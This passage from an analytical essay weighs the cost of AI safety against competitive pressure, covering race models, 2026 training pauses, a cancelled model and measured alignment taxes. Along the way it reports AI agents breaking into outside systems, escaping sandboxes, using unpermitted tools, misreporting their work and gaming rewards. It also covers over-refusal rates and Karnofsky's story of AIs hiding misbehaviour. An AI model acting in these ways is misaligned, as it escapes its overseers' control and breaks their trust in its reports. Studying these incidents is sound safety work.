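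If the three companies race, this progress takes 18 months and carries a 75 percent chance of catastrophe, both figures taken from a scenario by the AI Futures Project. If all three follow a common rule that maximises their joint gains, the same progress takes 69 months and the chance of catastrophe falls to 4.1 percent. The extra 51 months are in effect a very large time-to-deployment tax, which none of the companies would accept alone.

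Gan also considers what would happen if every company spent 25 percent of its computation on safety instead of 5 percent. If they kept racing, the chance of catastrophe would fall only to about 54 percent.

Gan attributes most of the difference between racing and the common rule to the commercial prize for arriving first, but this conclusion partly reflects how Gan set up the model. The other motives for speed were too weak to explain why companies would put half their computation into capability research, so Gan made competition for the prize strong enough to account for the rest. With different starting assumptions, the prize matters less. If the race at full speed is shorter than about 13 months, no strength of competition produces the assumed split of computation.

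The closest thing to a test is an experiment with people. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) paired up participants for a simple race. In each round, a player chose either Safe, which moved them one step forward, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half steps and gave a larger immediate payoff. The race lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20 percent chance of being the last. Players who won or tied could suffer a setback, and the more often they had chosen Unsafe, the more likely it was. The maximum chance of a setback was 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group.

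Risk compensation implies that players should choose Unsafe more often when it is less dangerous. Fernández Domingos and Han found only weak evidence for this. Their planned comparison, between the 60 and 90 percent groups, showed no significant difference. People took more risks in the 10 percent group, but from the second round onward the level of risk didn't significantly predict their choices.

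The other player's behaviour mattered more. Participants were more likely to choose Unsafe if their opponent just had, and they tended to take more risks when behind than when ahead. This fits the idea of a desperate laggard. But Fernández Domingos and Han looked for this pattern after their planned hypotheses had failed, so the finding is exploratory, and someone should repeat the experiment before we rely on it much.

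A setback in this game hurt only the player who had taken the risk, so the experiment doesn't show how people treat a danger they share with their rivals. It is still relevant to the model by Stafford and colleagues, who report that their results also hold when a disaster mainly harms the state that caused it. The players were also individuals in a short game, with no investors, safety staff or customers to answer to. AI systems would probably be a poor substitute for human players in further tests, because leading language models that played the same race in *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) used more extreme strategies than people did.

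The experiment also did not vary the alignment tax. A player who chose Safe always gave up a third of the progress available in that round, whichever group they were in. A version that cut this loss to 5 percent for some players would be a much better test of whether people stop skipping safety precautions when safety slows them down only slightly.

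## What AI developers have given up for safety

If the argument from competition is right, developers will refuse a large alignment tax, or accept it and fall behind. For a long time there were few cases to test this against. In August 2026, OpenAI slowed work on a model called Astra. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) describes this as possibly the first time a frontier developer had committed to slowing one of its own models over the danger of cyberattacks. By the end of November, OpenAI and Anthropic had each paused or delayed training twice, and OpenAI had cancelled a model.

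Some of these measures guard against thieves and criminal users as well as AI systems that disobey. They are therefore evidence of what developers will give up for safety in general, and only partly for alignment.

### OpenAI's two pauses

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Soon afterwards, OpenAI found early evidence that Astra, then unreleased, might be able to attack well-protected systems without human guidance.

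According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company first halted research runs in which its frontier models could execute code or use tools that reach the internet. For two weeks, it also paused reinforcement learning on the latest models it intended to release. In this stage of training, a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold for longer, until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026).

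OpenAI said the new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", but it published no total. In August, Fortune (2026) reported an outside estimate that OpenAI had spent $4 million to $15 million on computation to investigate the break-in. That is far less than the $100 million or more that a frontier training run often costs, but it leaves out the delay, which was probably the larger loss. Work on customer products continued. Smaller training runs resumed under stricter controls after the two weeks, though OpenAI was still holding back some experimental runs on 1 September.

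Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that OpenAI released Astra on 3 September. The large run had restarted only six days earlier, but it was for later versions of Astra, so pausing it didn't delay the launch by the same amount. OpenAI says it delayed parts of Astra's own development and release over "several weeks".

At launch, OpenAI also limited access to Astra's most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers, and planned to open them to more defenders later. It warned customers that its safety checks would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, even work unrelated to security. These interruptions are the same kind of tax that DALL·E 2 had, and they last as long as the checks do. OpenAI says it will keep adjusting the checks to reduce the interruptions.

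The second pause began around 20 September, after a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. This time OpenAI stopped both reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models. It then had teams of AI agents try to break out of its restricted research environments, and they found previously unknown software flaws. OpenAI fixed these and resumed training on 1 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the pause lasted 11 days.

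Customers would hardly have noticed the pause in OpenAI's training. The company launched two other models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, in the same week that training was paused (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*). Anthropic also released a new model, Claude Opus 5.5, on 22 September. A pause in training reduces what a company can sell some months later, but OpenAI may be able to make up the 11 days.

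### A cancelled model

OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, confirming the decision on 28 September, a day before its annual developer conference. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model hadn't quite met the company's standard for staying within its authorisation and for telling users what work it had done, according to The Citizen's *OpenAI halts GPT‑6.1 Astra launch over safety flaws*.

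OpenAI chose not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, which was more capable than the original Astra but worse at respecting restrictions. Origo's *Túl veszélyesnek bizonyult az új ChatGPT-modell, az OpenAI inkább nem adja ki* (2026) reports that OpenAI had designed the model to work more independently and to keep trying when it met an obstacle, and that in tests it sometimes tried to use tools it had no permission for. Those design changes seem to be partly responsible for the unauthorized attempts. The original Astra had been both more capable than its predecessor and better at respecting restrictions. In a test based on the Hugging Face break-in, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack surrounding systems in 56 percent of runs, and the original Astra never did.

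OpenAI's cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra is the clearest case so far of a company giving up performance for safety, but safety wasn't the only reason for it. Few businesses want an agent that exceeds its permissions and then misreports what it did. OpenAI's agents had already entered US federal websites and an Australian health database without authorisation, and the company had apologised for how it handled the Australian case. Releasing another model with the same fault would have been bad for business and might have led to lawsuits. Origo also reports that OpenAI may use the base of GPT-6.1 Astra to train later models, which would reduce the loss.

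### What Anthropic gave up

Anthropic gave up some development time before it had any public incident to respond to. In February 2026 it discarded three days of training on a model called Mythos Preview, which had started to game its rewards. In April it froze all changes to its reinforcement learning environments (the practice tasks its models train on) for about a month, and found problems in more than 10 percent of the environments.

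In the same period, Anthropic moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and its product teams stopped work on most new features, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). The 2026 report also says that most teams had met their security targets by early summer. Some of this work also benefits the company, because better security makes its models harder to steal.

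At the end of July, Anthropic reported that its models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during tests. It paused the riskier training environments for several weeks. According to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026), the company wanted time to install real-time monitoring and strengthen the barriers around its test systems. Most of the training had resumed by 31 August, though some environments stayed closed until a person could review them or a better monitor was ready.

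Nolan (2026) noted in Fortune that Anthropic was the second leading developer to reveal such a pause. The first was OpenAI, its closest rival, which paused for two weeks the same summer. Neither company can have gained much on the other while both were partly stopped, so each lost less by pausing than it would have alone, even though they had not agreed to pause.

Anthropic may have made its largest sacrifice for safety earlier. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post, reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote on X in October that the company had held back its Mythos model from February to June and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, claims more generally that Anthropic has often sacrificed revenue or large parts of its commercial lead. If he is right about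 Mythos, a developer has knowingly given up part of its lead for safety. The evidence is weak, though, because he made the claim months later and nobody outside the company can tell how long the lead was.

On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. He said no incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if its security and safety work was still unsatisfactory in January, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. The company also paused the general release of new frontier models. After training each model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using that model for research that makes later models more capable.

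Two things make the delay less of a sacrifice. Smaller-scale research continues, and Amodei concedes that it will recover some of the lost time, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). Anthropic also had new products to sell, because it had released two models, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, on 9 November.

Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see when training starts, and that Anthropic alone decides when the work is good enough. The objection is fair, but the delay is probably real. Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in the prospectus for its share offering, filed on 26 October, and a company that misleads investors in a prospectus can face serious legal trouble. It also warned there that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors. The shares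 rose about 7 percent on the day of Amodei's announcement. Index funds had to buy the stock that day, so the rise doesn't show that investors liked the delay, but they weren't alarmed by it.

Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Anthropic was holding off during this period but hadn't yet announced its delay. Google's releases show how active the competition was while Anthropic waited, though not that Google skimped on safety.

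Some other delays in 2026 were not voluntary. In July, Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic had suspended its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that OpenAI had been forced to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 after officials assessed its capabilities. These cases show that a company can survive a few weeks without its best product, but not that it would choose to do so.

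### Promises that depend on rivals

In February 2026, Anthropic withdrew its commitment to pause the training of powerful models if their capabilities outran its ability to control them. The change came in version 3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards it will apply as its models improve. Semafor reported, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. Anthropic said the world could become less safe if one careful developer stopped while the others went ahead.

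This is very close to the argument from competition, and it comes from a company whose founders wanted to show that careful development could succeed commercially. In the notation used earlier, *W*, the most that Anthropic has promised to bear, now depends on its lead, and with no lead the promise requires no pause. If three developers were level and all had this rule, none of them would have to pause, however dangerous their models were, although the old pledge would have required all three to do so.

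In April 2025, OpenAI revised its safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, so that it may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI says it would first confirm that the danger had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. The clause is therefore much narrower than permission to match whatever competitors do, but a reckless company could still cause a careful one to lower its standards without either breaking a promise.

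Both companies can still do more than their clauses require. Anthropic, for example, weakened its pledge in February but still delayed a training run in November. A company may prefer to keep that choice, but rivals, governments and the public can't rely on restraint that it can end whenever it likes, and they have less reason to hold back in return.

### Calls to slow down together

On 28 July, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies published a letter, "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for deliberately controlling the pace of automated AI development. According to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, the signatories included Amodei, two of his co-founders, and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. The letter had 1,324 signatories by the time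 Willison wrote about it on his weblog.

The letter did not commit its signatories to slow down. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, strongly endorsed it but pointed out that the signatories wanted mechanisms for later use, not a change of pace now. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that developers increasingly agreed a slowdown might soon be necessary but believed no company could risk slowing down alone.

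Amodei went further in September. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposed three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators, working inside the company, the kind of access an employee has.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and limits on the pace of progress.
3. Democratic governments seek an agreement with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed only to the first step. This requires giving up something, but it doesn't directly make a model worse or delay it. The slowdown itself would require giving up more, and Amodei left that to coordination between companies. He argued that if companies slowed down together, they would gain time for safety work without losing any commercial advantage. This may be true of their position relative to each other, but they would all have to wait longer for the profits from new models.

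Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed that the industry should slow down and said his company would also admit evaluators. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, endorsed the idea too, but said research was unlikely to slow and companies could instead keep new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Keeping capabilities from the public would do little about a loss of control that starts inside a company. The Hugging Face break-in happened during a company's own testing, and a model that customers can't use may still help to build its successor, which is the danger Anthropic's 14-day rule is aimed at.

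Even a safety commitment that hardly slows development has proved hard to keep in full. By December Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators, but Mowshowitz argued in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was giving them everything an employee would see. He says full access is expensive and annoying because the companies have trade secrets to protect. If he is right, competition is limiting what evaluators can see.

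### How much the payments tell us

The earlier conversion from delay to training compute, based on effective compute growing fifteenfold a year, gives a rough idea of how much developers gave up in these cases. The table also compares each delay with a three-month lead. According to Freedom Bunker, Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

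| Pause or delay | Length | Equivalent training overhead | Share of a three-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, September | 11 days | about 9% | 12% |
| OpenAI, summer | 14 days | about 11% | 15% |
| Anthropic, from November | at least 42 days | at least 37% | at least 46% |

These figures are calculated from the length of each delay, as if all work had stopped. Other work continued each time, so the real losses were probably smaller. The table omits Anthropic's summer pause because it affected only some training environments and the company gave its length only as "several weeks".

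Developers will accept a higher alignment tax than the simplest version of the argument implies. Leike thought that even a 10 percent performance tax might be prohibitive, yet two companies have accepted delays equivalent to overheads of around 10 percent or more. The comparison is loose, because Leike was thinking of customers who find a product worse every day, and these delays ended or have a planned end. A company can absorb a six-week delay once, but the losses would add up if it had to accept one before every new model while its rivals didn't.

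Most of the developers' sacrifices for safety also followed an accident. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI had to worry about its reputation and about regulators, and it had seen what could go wrong. Both of its pauses came after an escape of some kind. The argument from competition is mainly about a failure that nobody has experienced, so there would be no accident to prompt a developer to act. Anthropic's April freeze and November delay are better evidence of what developers would do in that situation, since the company says no incident forced either one.

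Being careful can also benefit a company, which offsets some of what it gives up. Amodei says many recruits join Anthropic because of a particular safety practice. He says he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and that those companies then become much more interested in the practice. This is his own account, but competition could plausibly reward safety in this way, at least while skilled researchers are scarce and care about safety.

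The largest gap in the evidence is that Anthropic and OpenAI were both at or near the front when they made sacrifices for safety. In September, the newsletter writer Alberto Romero judged in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that the two companies dominated the frontier and that others would struggle to catch up. A leader that gives up six weeks may still be ahead afterwards. It would be a harder test if a company that had already dropped to third place and was losing customers still delayed its next model because it wasn't sure the model was safe, but none of the cases from 2026 is like this. The closest evidence is what the companies have written in advance about that situation, in which both Anthropic and OpenAI have reserved the right to do less.

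## What alignment costs in current AI models

Pauses and delays slow a developer down, but alignment can also make the model itself worse. Researchers have measured this performance tax since 2021, usually by testing a model before and after safety training. Their results range from a small gain to a loss of about two thirds of a model's reasoning score. Much of this variation comes from differences in training method, model size and choice of tests.

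### The first measurements

InstructGPT did worse than GPT-3 on some standard tests. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, reduced these losses by mixing text from GPT-3's original training data into the new training. The model then kept practising ordinary text prediction while it learned to produce answers that people rated highly. These are the scores, out of 100, for the versions with 175 billion parameters:

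| Test | GPT-3 | Human feedback only | Original training data mixed in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading comprehension (SQuAD) | 69.8 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| Reading with arithmetic (DROP) | 35.3 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| French to English translation | 39.9 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
| Choosing how a passage continues (HellaSwag) | 79.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |

Each prompt in these tests included a few worked examples. Without them, the repair was much less successful. On DROP, GPT-3 scored 27.5 without examples, the model trained with human feedback alone scored 13.1, and mixing in the original data raised this only to 15.2. So the remaining tax on this test is about 5 percent with worked examples and about 45 percent without them.

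During this kind of training, OpenAI penalises the model for drifting too far from its starting point. The researchers tried a simpler repair, making this penalty 100 times stronger on a small model, but the lost scores didn't fully recover.

Mixing in the extra text doubled the training time, so OpenAI in effect swapped some performance tax for development tax. The trade was worthwhile because the whole run took little computation. It used 60 petaflop/s-days (a petaflop/s-day is a day's work for a computer that does a million billion operations per second), which is 1.6 percent of the 3,640 used for GPT-3. Leike's rough guess for InstructGPT's whole development cost, 5 to 20 percent of GPT-3's, is several times higher, probably because it also covers staff, raters and new software.

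In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), Askell, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic studied how the alignment tax changes with model size. They used a very light alignment method, a 4,600-word prompt containing 14 invented conversations with a polite and accurate assistant, on models with 13 million to 52 billion parameters. On two tests of writing Python code, the prompt made the small models worse, apparently by confusing them, but improved the 13- and 52-billion-parameter models. On Lambada, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, it slightly worsened performance at every size.

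A long prompt also uses compute every time the model processes it, and it takes up space that the user might need. Askell and colleagues avoided both problems by training a model to respond as if the prompt were there. People comparing the two versions preferred the one with the real prompt, but only 53 percent of the time. A developer can therefore sometimes replace a long prompt with one-time training and lose very little.

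Bai and colleagues used a much stronger method in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022). Their small models showed "severe" alignment taxes on a wide variety of tests. The models with 13 and 52 billion parameters did better than before on tests without worked examples, and as well as before on tests with them. The training also made models that had already been trained on computer code better at programming. They concluded that alignment had "essentially no cost to performance".

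This suggested that the tax would mostly disappear as models grew. But Askell and colleagues had already warned that more intensive alignment methods might still impose one. Within three years, developers were training a new kind of model, and other researchers found a large alignment tax in it.

### The tax on reasoning

A reasoning model writes out a long series of steps before it answers. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested whether safety training damages this ability. They trained s1.1-32B, an open reasoning model with 32 billion parameters, on 1,000 harmful questions paired with safe responses. They tried two sets of examples. Those in DirectRefusal contain a short, fixed piece of reasoning followed by a refusal, while those drawn from SafeChain contain long reasoning.

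They then tested the model on three sets of difficult maths and science questions and on 1,000 harmful questions that it hadn't seen in training.

| Model | Average reasoning score | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| After reasoning training | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| After reasoning training and DirectRefusal | 32.5% | 0.8% |
| After reasoning training and SafeChain | 56.3% | 30.8% |

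The tax is 49 percent for DirectRefusal and 11 percent for SafeChain, using the formula (*U* − *A*)/*U* with the reasoning model as the baseline. DirectRefusal left the model worse at reasoning than it had been before any reasoning training, plausibly because 1,000 examples of very brief reasoning taught it to stop reasoning too early.

SafeChain had the lower alignment tax, but it also improved safety much less, so the two taxes aren't directly comparable. On another model, LIMO, SafeChain lowered the score on graduate-level science questions from 49.5 to 41.4 percent, and the rate of harmful answers rose slightly, from 29.5 to 30.5 percent.

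The development tax was tiny by comparison, since the safety training took only 10 to 15 minutes on eight high-end chips. A company would be unlikely to release a product after such crude training, so the 49 percent figure is better evidence of how badly a quick fix can go than of what frontier developers give up.

Huang and colleagues also noticed that a DeepSeek model lost only one point on the science questions when they trained it on SafeChain, whose examples came from a larger DeepSeek model. They suspected that safety examples do less damage when they resemble what the model would already write.

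Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, tested this idea by having the model rewrite the safety examples in its own words before training on them. They used a version of the same reasoning model with 7 billion parameters, and three sets of examples:

| Safety examples | Reasoning before | After original examples | After rewritten examples | Remaining tax |
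|---|---|---|---|---|
| DirectRefusal | 57.8% | 18.5% | 48.7% | 16% |
| STAR-1 | 57.8% | 40.7% | 44.1% | 24% |
| R1-ACT | 57.8% | 21.1% | 42.3% | 27% |

Rewriting recovered most of the loss in one case and very little in another. Safety barely changed, except that the rewritten DirectRefusal examples lowered the average safety score from 99.5 to 96.3 percent. Xie and colleagues also found that as few as 10 examples could make the model refuse harmful requests effectively. They take this as a sign that the model could already identify harmful requests and needed only a few examples to act on that ability.

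A more ambitious reply came in November. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, claim to have effectively eliminated the safety tax. They train a model on safety problems and reasoning problems together, which is similar to OpenAI's repair of 2022, and add a mathematical correction. At each step of training, the computer works out one adjustment to the model's parameters that would improve safety, *g*ₛ, and another that would improve reasoning, *g*ᵣ. If the two conflict, it removes the part of the safety adjustment that would make reasoning worse:

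$$\tilde{g}_s = g_s - \frac{\min(0,\; g_s \cdot g_r)}{\lVert g_r \rVert^2}\, g_r$$

In a toy model with two parameters, if the safety adjustment is (3, −1) and the reasoning adjustment is (0, 1), the corrected safety adjustment is (3, 0). The correction removes only the part that interferes with reasoning. The guarantee holds exactly only for infinitely small steps, but Sun and colleagues show that the remaining loss stays small if the steps are small.

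The results are much better than the earlier ones. For a model with 7 billion parameters, the average score on five tests of maths, coding and knowledge fell from 65.5 to 64.8, a tax of 1 percent, while its average safety score rose from 44 to 93. Two other models, with 1.5 and 14 billion parameters, even gained slightly.

This does not prove that the tax is gone. The average obscures a drop on LiveCodeBench, a difficult coding test, where the 7-billion-parameter model's score fell from 39.8 to 33.7, a tax of 15 percent. The method also gives the model extra practice at reasoning, so a fairer baseline would be the same model with the same practice but no safety training. Compared with that baseline, even the small gains might be losses.

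The biggest problem is that the model became much too cautious. Sun and colleagues tested it on harmless prompts that superficially resemble harmful ones. Before safety training, the 7-billion-parameter model wrongly refused 4.7 percent of them. After training, the version whose safety scores match the main results refused 47.7 percent. Further training on harmless examples reduced this to 22.3 percent, but also lowered the safety score on two tests from 99 to 96. These prompts are far trickier than what most people type, so the rate in ordinary use would be much lower. But the reasoning tests can't detect this kind of tax, because the model has no reason to refuse a maths problem.

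*A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* concluded in 2025 that methods for reducing the alignment tax still left a slight loss. That description is still fair if we count wrongful refusals, although the reasoning loss has become much smaller. Another survey, *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), points out that studies of the tax measure different things, and argues for measuring safety and usefulness together instead of assuming that some loss is unavoidable. Sun and colleagues' refusal figures illustrate why this matters.

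### Filters around a model

A developer can also filter a model's conversations without changing the model. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Anthropic tested separate, smaller models that screen conversations with its assistant Claude and block dangerous material, such as help with making biological weapons.

These filters guard against misuse by malicious users. They aren't designed to catch a model that pursues its own goals, which is an alignment problem. The figures are still useful here because they are among the few that come from a frontier company's real traffic and include the overhead of running a safeguard every day.

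The filters added 23.7 percent to the computation needed to run the model. This is a 23.7 percent tax in Leike's unit, more than twice the level he thought might be prohibitive for a company with competitors. The estimate assumes an efficient set-up, such as one that stores and reuses repeated calculations. On a random sample of 5,000 conversations from free and paying users, the filters raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or 19 conversations, though some of those refusals may have been correct.

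*Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), the successor, greatly reduced the computation. It adds a probe, a simple formula applied to the main model's internal activity. A probe needs very little extra computation because it reuses what the main model has already computed. Anthropic's best probe was almost as good at stopping attacks as a filter based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a complete language model. Probes and filters also tend to make different mistakes, so they work well together.

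In the combined system, the probe can check every conversation, and the filter, which uses more computation, only has to read those the probe flags. In a hypothetical case where the filter adds 20 percent to the computation for each conversation it reads and the probe flags 1 conversation in 100, the filter adds only 0.2 percent to the total. In Anthropic's tests on material about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, the combination was more robust than the small filter alone and used 100 times less computation.

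The hundredfold saving is relative to the small filter, not the 2025 system, so dividing 23.7 percent by 100 would not give the new tax. The wrongful refusals are also hard to compare. Anthropic set every system in the 2026 comparison to refuse 0.1 percent of conversations in a public collection, so that it could see which one stopped the most attacks at that level. The 0.1 percent figure therefore doesn't measure how often customers run into a refusal.

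Even so, this is the clearest case of researchers cutting a running tax by a large factor within about a year. It supports Christiano's view that research can greatly reduce a tax, at least when developers can specify exactly what they want to block.

### Evidence for a negative tax

The best-known evidence for a negative alignment tax is that people preferred a small InstructGPT model to the far larger raw GPT-3. When both models had 175 billion parameters, people preferred InstructGPT 85 percent of the time, and 71 percent of the time when GPT-3's prompt included worked examples. InstructGPT also made up information about half as often in tasks that called for using only a given text, at 21 percent compared with 41 percent.

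Ouyang and colleagues note that InstructGPT's training made GPT-3 more useful than making it 100 times larger would have, and used a small fraction of the computation. Most of the test prompts came from people already using early versions of InstructGPT, which may have biased the comparison in its favour, but the bias would have to be large to explain a gap of this size.

In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, Leike guesses that most of OpenAI's customers would still prefer InstructGPT even if the raw model could use a lot of extra computation on each answer. He also notes that the comparison leaves out content restrictions, which may have their own alignment tax.

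A raw model is a weak baseline, and the purpose of the training also matters. When explicitly asked for toxic text, InstructGPT produced much more of it than GPT-3 did, because it was better at following instructions. Bai and colleagues found a tension between helpfulness and harmlessness, although larger models handled it better. The negative tax is therefore well established for training a model to do what users ask, but not for safeguards that customers don't notice or don't want.

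Holden Karnofsky accepts that companies will have commercial reasons to do a lot of safety training, but thinks this could make matters worse. *How we could stumble into AI catastrophe* tells a hypothetical story that begins with customer service AIs that give false information, offer dangerous advice and insult customers. Companies train them to stop, the problems become rare, and people conclude that the market has taken care of safety.

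Later in the story, much more capable systems fake research data to get good ratings, or steal money when their task is to earn it. Companies again penalise the misbehaviour they catch, and the systems learn to avoid getting caught, much like Christiano's employee with his performance reviews. By the end, a chart showing fewer incidents reassures everyone, though it may mean very little.

Karnofsky describes two problems with judging an AI's safety from its behavior. He calls one the Lance Armstrong problem, after the cyclist who seemed clean for years because he hid his drug use well. An AI could likewise seem safe because it hides bad behavior well. The other is the King Lear problem, which is that it's hard to know how someone will behave once they have power over you when you've only seen them without it. Training that makes a product pleasant and reliable doesn't solve either problem.

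Karnofsky presents the story only as a way to picture the danger, and it isn't evidence that any of this will happen. Current models give some support to the weaker claim that a model can give good answers despite underlying problems. Sun and colleagues ran a test that judges a model's written reasoning as well as its answer. DeepSeek-R1, a very large reasoning model, gave safe answers 95 percent of the time, but its reasoning passed only 38 percent of the time. The model wasn't necessarily hiding anything, and may just have failed to recognise the risk. But someone who looked only at the answers would have thought it much safer than the full test showed.

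A negative alignment tax on training that customers want is weak evidence about the tax on protection against failures they can't see. That second tax could still be large and positive. Averaging the two would give a reassuring figure that hardly helps predict whether developers will provide that protection.

### The price of a method for superhuman systems

Nearly all of these figures measure the alignment tax of making a model follow instructions or refuse harmful requests. The harmful requests are often mild. Huang and colleagues give the example of a user asking what the f-word is in Spanish. A model that refuses to answer is no less likely to seek power against its developers' wishes than one that answers.

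Refusals may also have an unusually low alignment tax. *EvalSafetyGap* describes evidence that some training changes a model's refusals more readily than its broader knowledge and reasoning, though it cautions that this doesn't show that safety as a whole is only a filter on top. In *Who Pays More for Safety?*, removing a single direction from a model's internal calculations was enough to create a version without refusals. If safety training makes such a small change, we'd expect its tax to be small. A method that reliably changed what a very capable system is trying to achieve might have to alter much more of the model, so its tax could be higher.

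*Alignment Pretraining* comes closer to the kind of alignment that matters here, because its method is meant to shape how a model tends to behave from early in training. The researchers say adding their text only slightly affected general capabilities, and they hope to remove this effect with minor changes. This is encouraging, but they tested the method on current models, and nobody knows whether the tendencies it produces would persist in a system much more capable than its overseers.

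Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged this limit, writing that their approach doesn't directly address the problems that occur only when aligning superhuman systems. Leike's warning that people will struggle to judge the work of much more capable models applies here too. People can compare two summaries of a news article fairly well, but they can't easily compare two computer chip designs that took an AI months of work. He thinks developers will need AI to help them judge such work, and researchers were still building the tools to do this well when he wrote.

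An adequate method could therefore have a far higher tax than anything in these studies, or it could have a low one. Large models had smaller taxes than small ones in 2021 and 2022, and researchers have since quickly reduced both the reasoning tax and the computation needed to run filters. But all of that progress depended on having a test that showed whether a method still worked after its tax was reduced. Anthropic could cut the computation for its filters because it could run the same attacks against every design and count how many got through. Researchers don't yet have an equivalent test for a superhuman system that might behave well only while people are watching, so they can't tell whether a method with a lower tax would still work on such a system.

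## How large a tax can be paid

Nobody can measure the alignment tax on a superhuman system yet, but we can estimate how large a tax different groups could bear. A company that sells a model can bear a tax until its customers leave, and a leading developer can bear one until a rival catches up. A society that feared a catastrophe might accept a far larger tax than either.

### What customers will put up with

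Leike's suggestion that even a 10 percent performance tax might be prohibitive applies to companies whose customers can switch easily. He measures the tax in extra computation, but customers notice only price and quality.

Suppose a company charges $100 for work that takes $40 of computation. A 10 percent tax raises its cost to $44, so it can raise its price by 4 percent, or keep its price and earn $56 instead of $60. Even a 100 percent tax would leave it a $20 profit at the original price. But if the computation costs $90, a 10 percent tax cuts the profit from $10 to $1. Leike's figure is therefore most plausible where competition has already pushed prices close to cost.

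The leading companies' models differed little in quality in spring 2026. Epoch AI, which combines many tests into a single capability score, gave GPT-5.5 158.2, Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash 156.3, Claude Opus 4.7 156.2 and Meta's Muse Spark 155.1. The uncertainty range around each score was more than 10 points wide. If alignment lowered a model's score by a point or two, no one could tell from the index, although customers who tried several models on their own work might notice.

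Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, set a looser limit on the tax. In June 2026 the best of them, GLM-5.2, scored 51 on an index by the testing company Artificial Analysis, while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 60 (yaroslavvb, 2026, *How far behind is open-source AI?*). If alignment had lowered Fable 5's score by those nine points, Anthropic's customers could have had the same quality by running GLM-5.2 on their own computers.

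Many customers pay for closed models even though they could download an open one. This suggests that they care about small differences in performance, and that a company would do better to charge slightly more for an aligned model than to make the model worse. The evidence is weak, because customers also pay for convenience and support.

### What a leader can absorb

A developer with a lead can spend some of it on alignment and still release first. If its lead is *L* years and effective compute grows by a factor *g* each year, the largest training overhead *t* it can absorb before a reckless rival draws level is given by

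$$1 + t = g^L$$

which is the earlier formula for turning an overhead into a delay, solved for the overhead.

Epoch AI reports that the best open-weight models have lagged the closed frontier by an average of four months since January 2026. With *g* = 15, a four-month lead would let the leader use 15^(1/3), or about 2.5, times as much computation as its rival to reach each level of capability without falling behind.

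| Lead | *g* = 10 | *g* = 15 | *g* = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.2 times | 1.3 times | 1.4 times |
| 3 months | 1.8 times | 2.0 times | 2.7 times |
| 4 months | 2.2 times | 2.5 times | 3.7 times |
| 7 months | 3.8 times | 4.9 times | 9.8 times |
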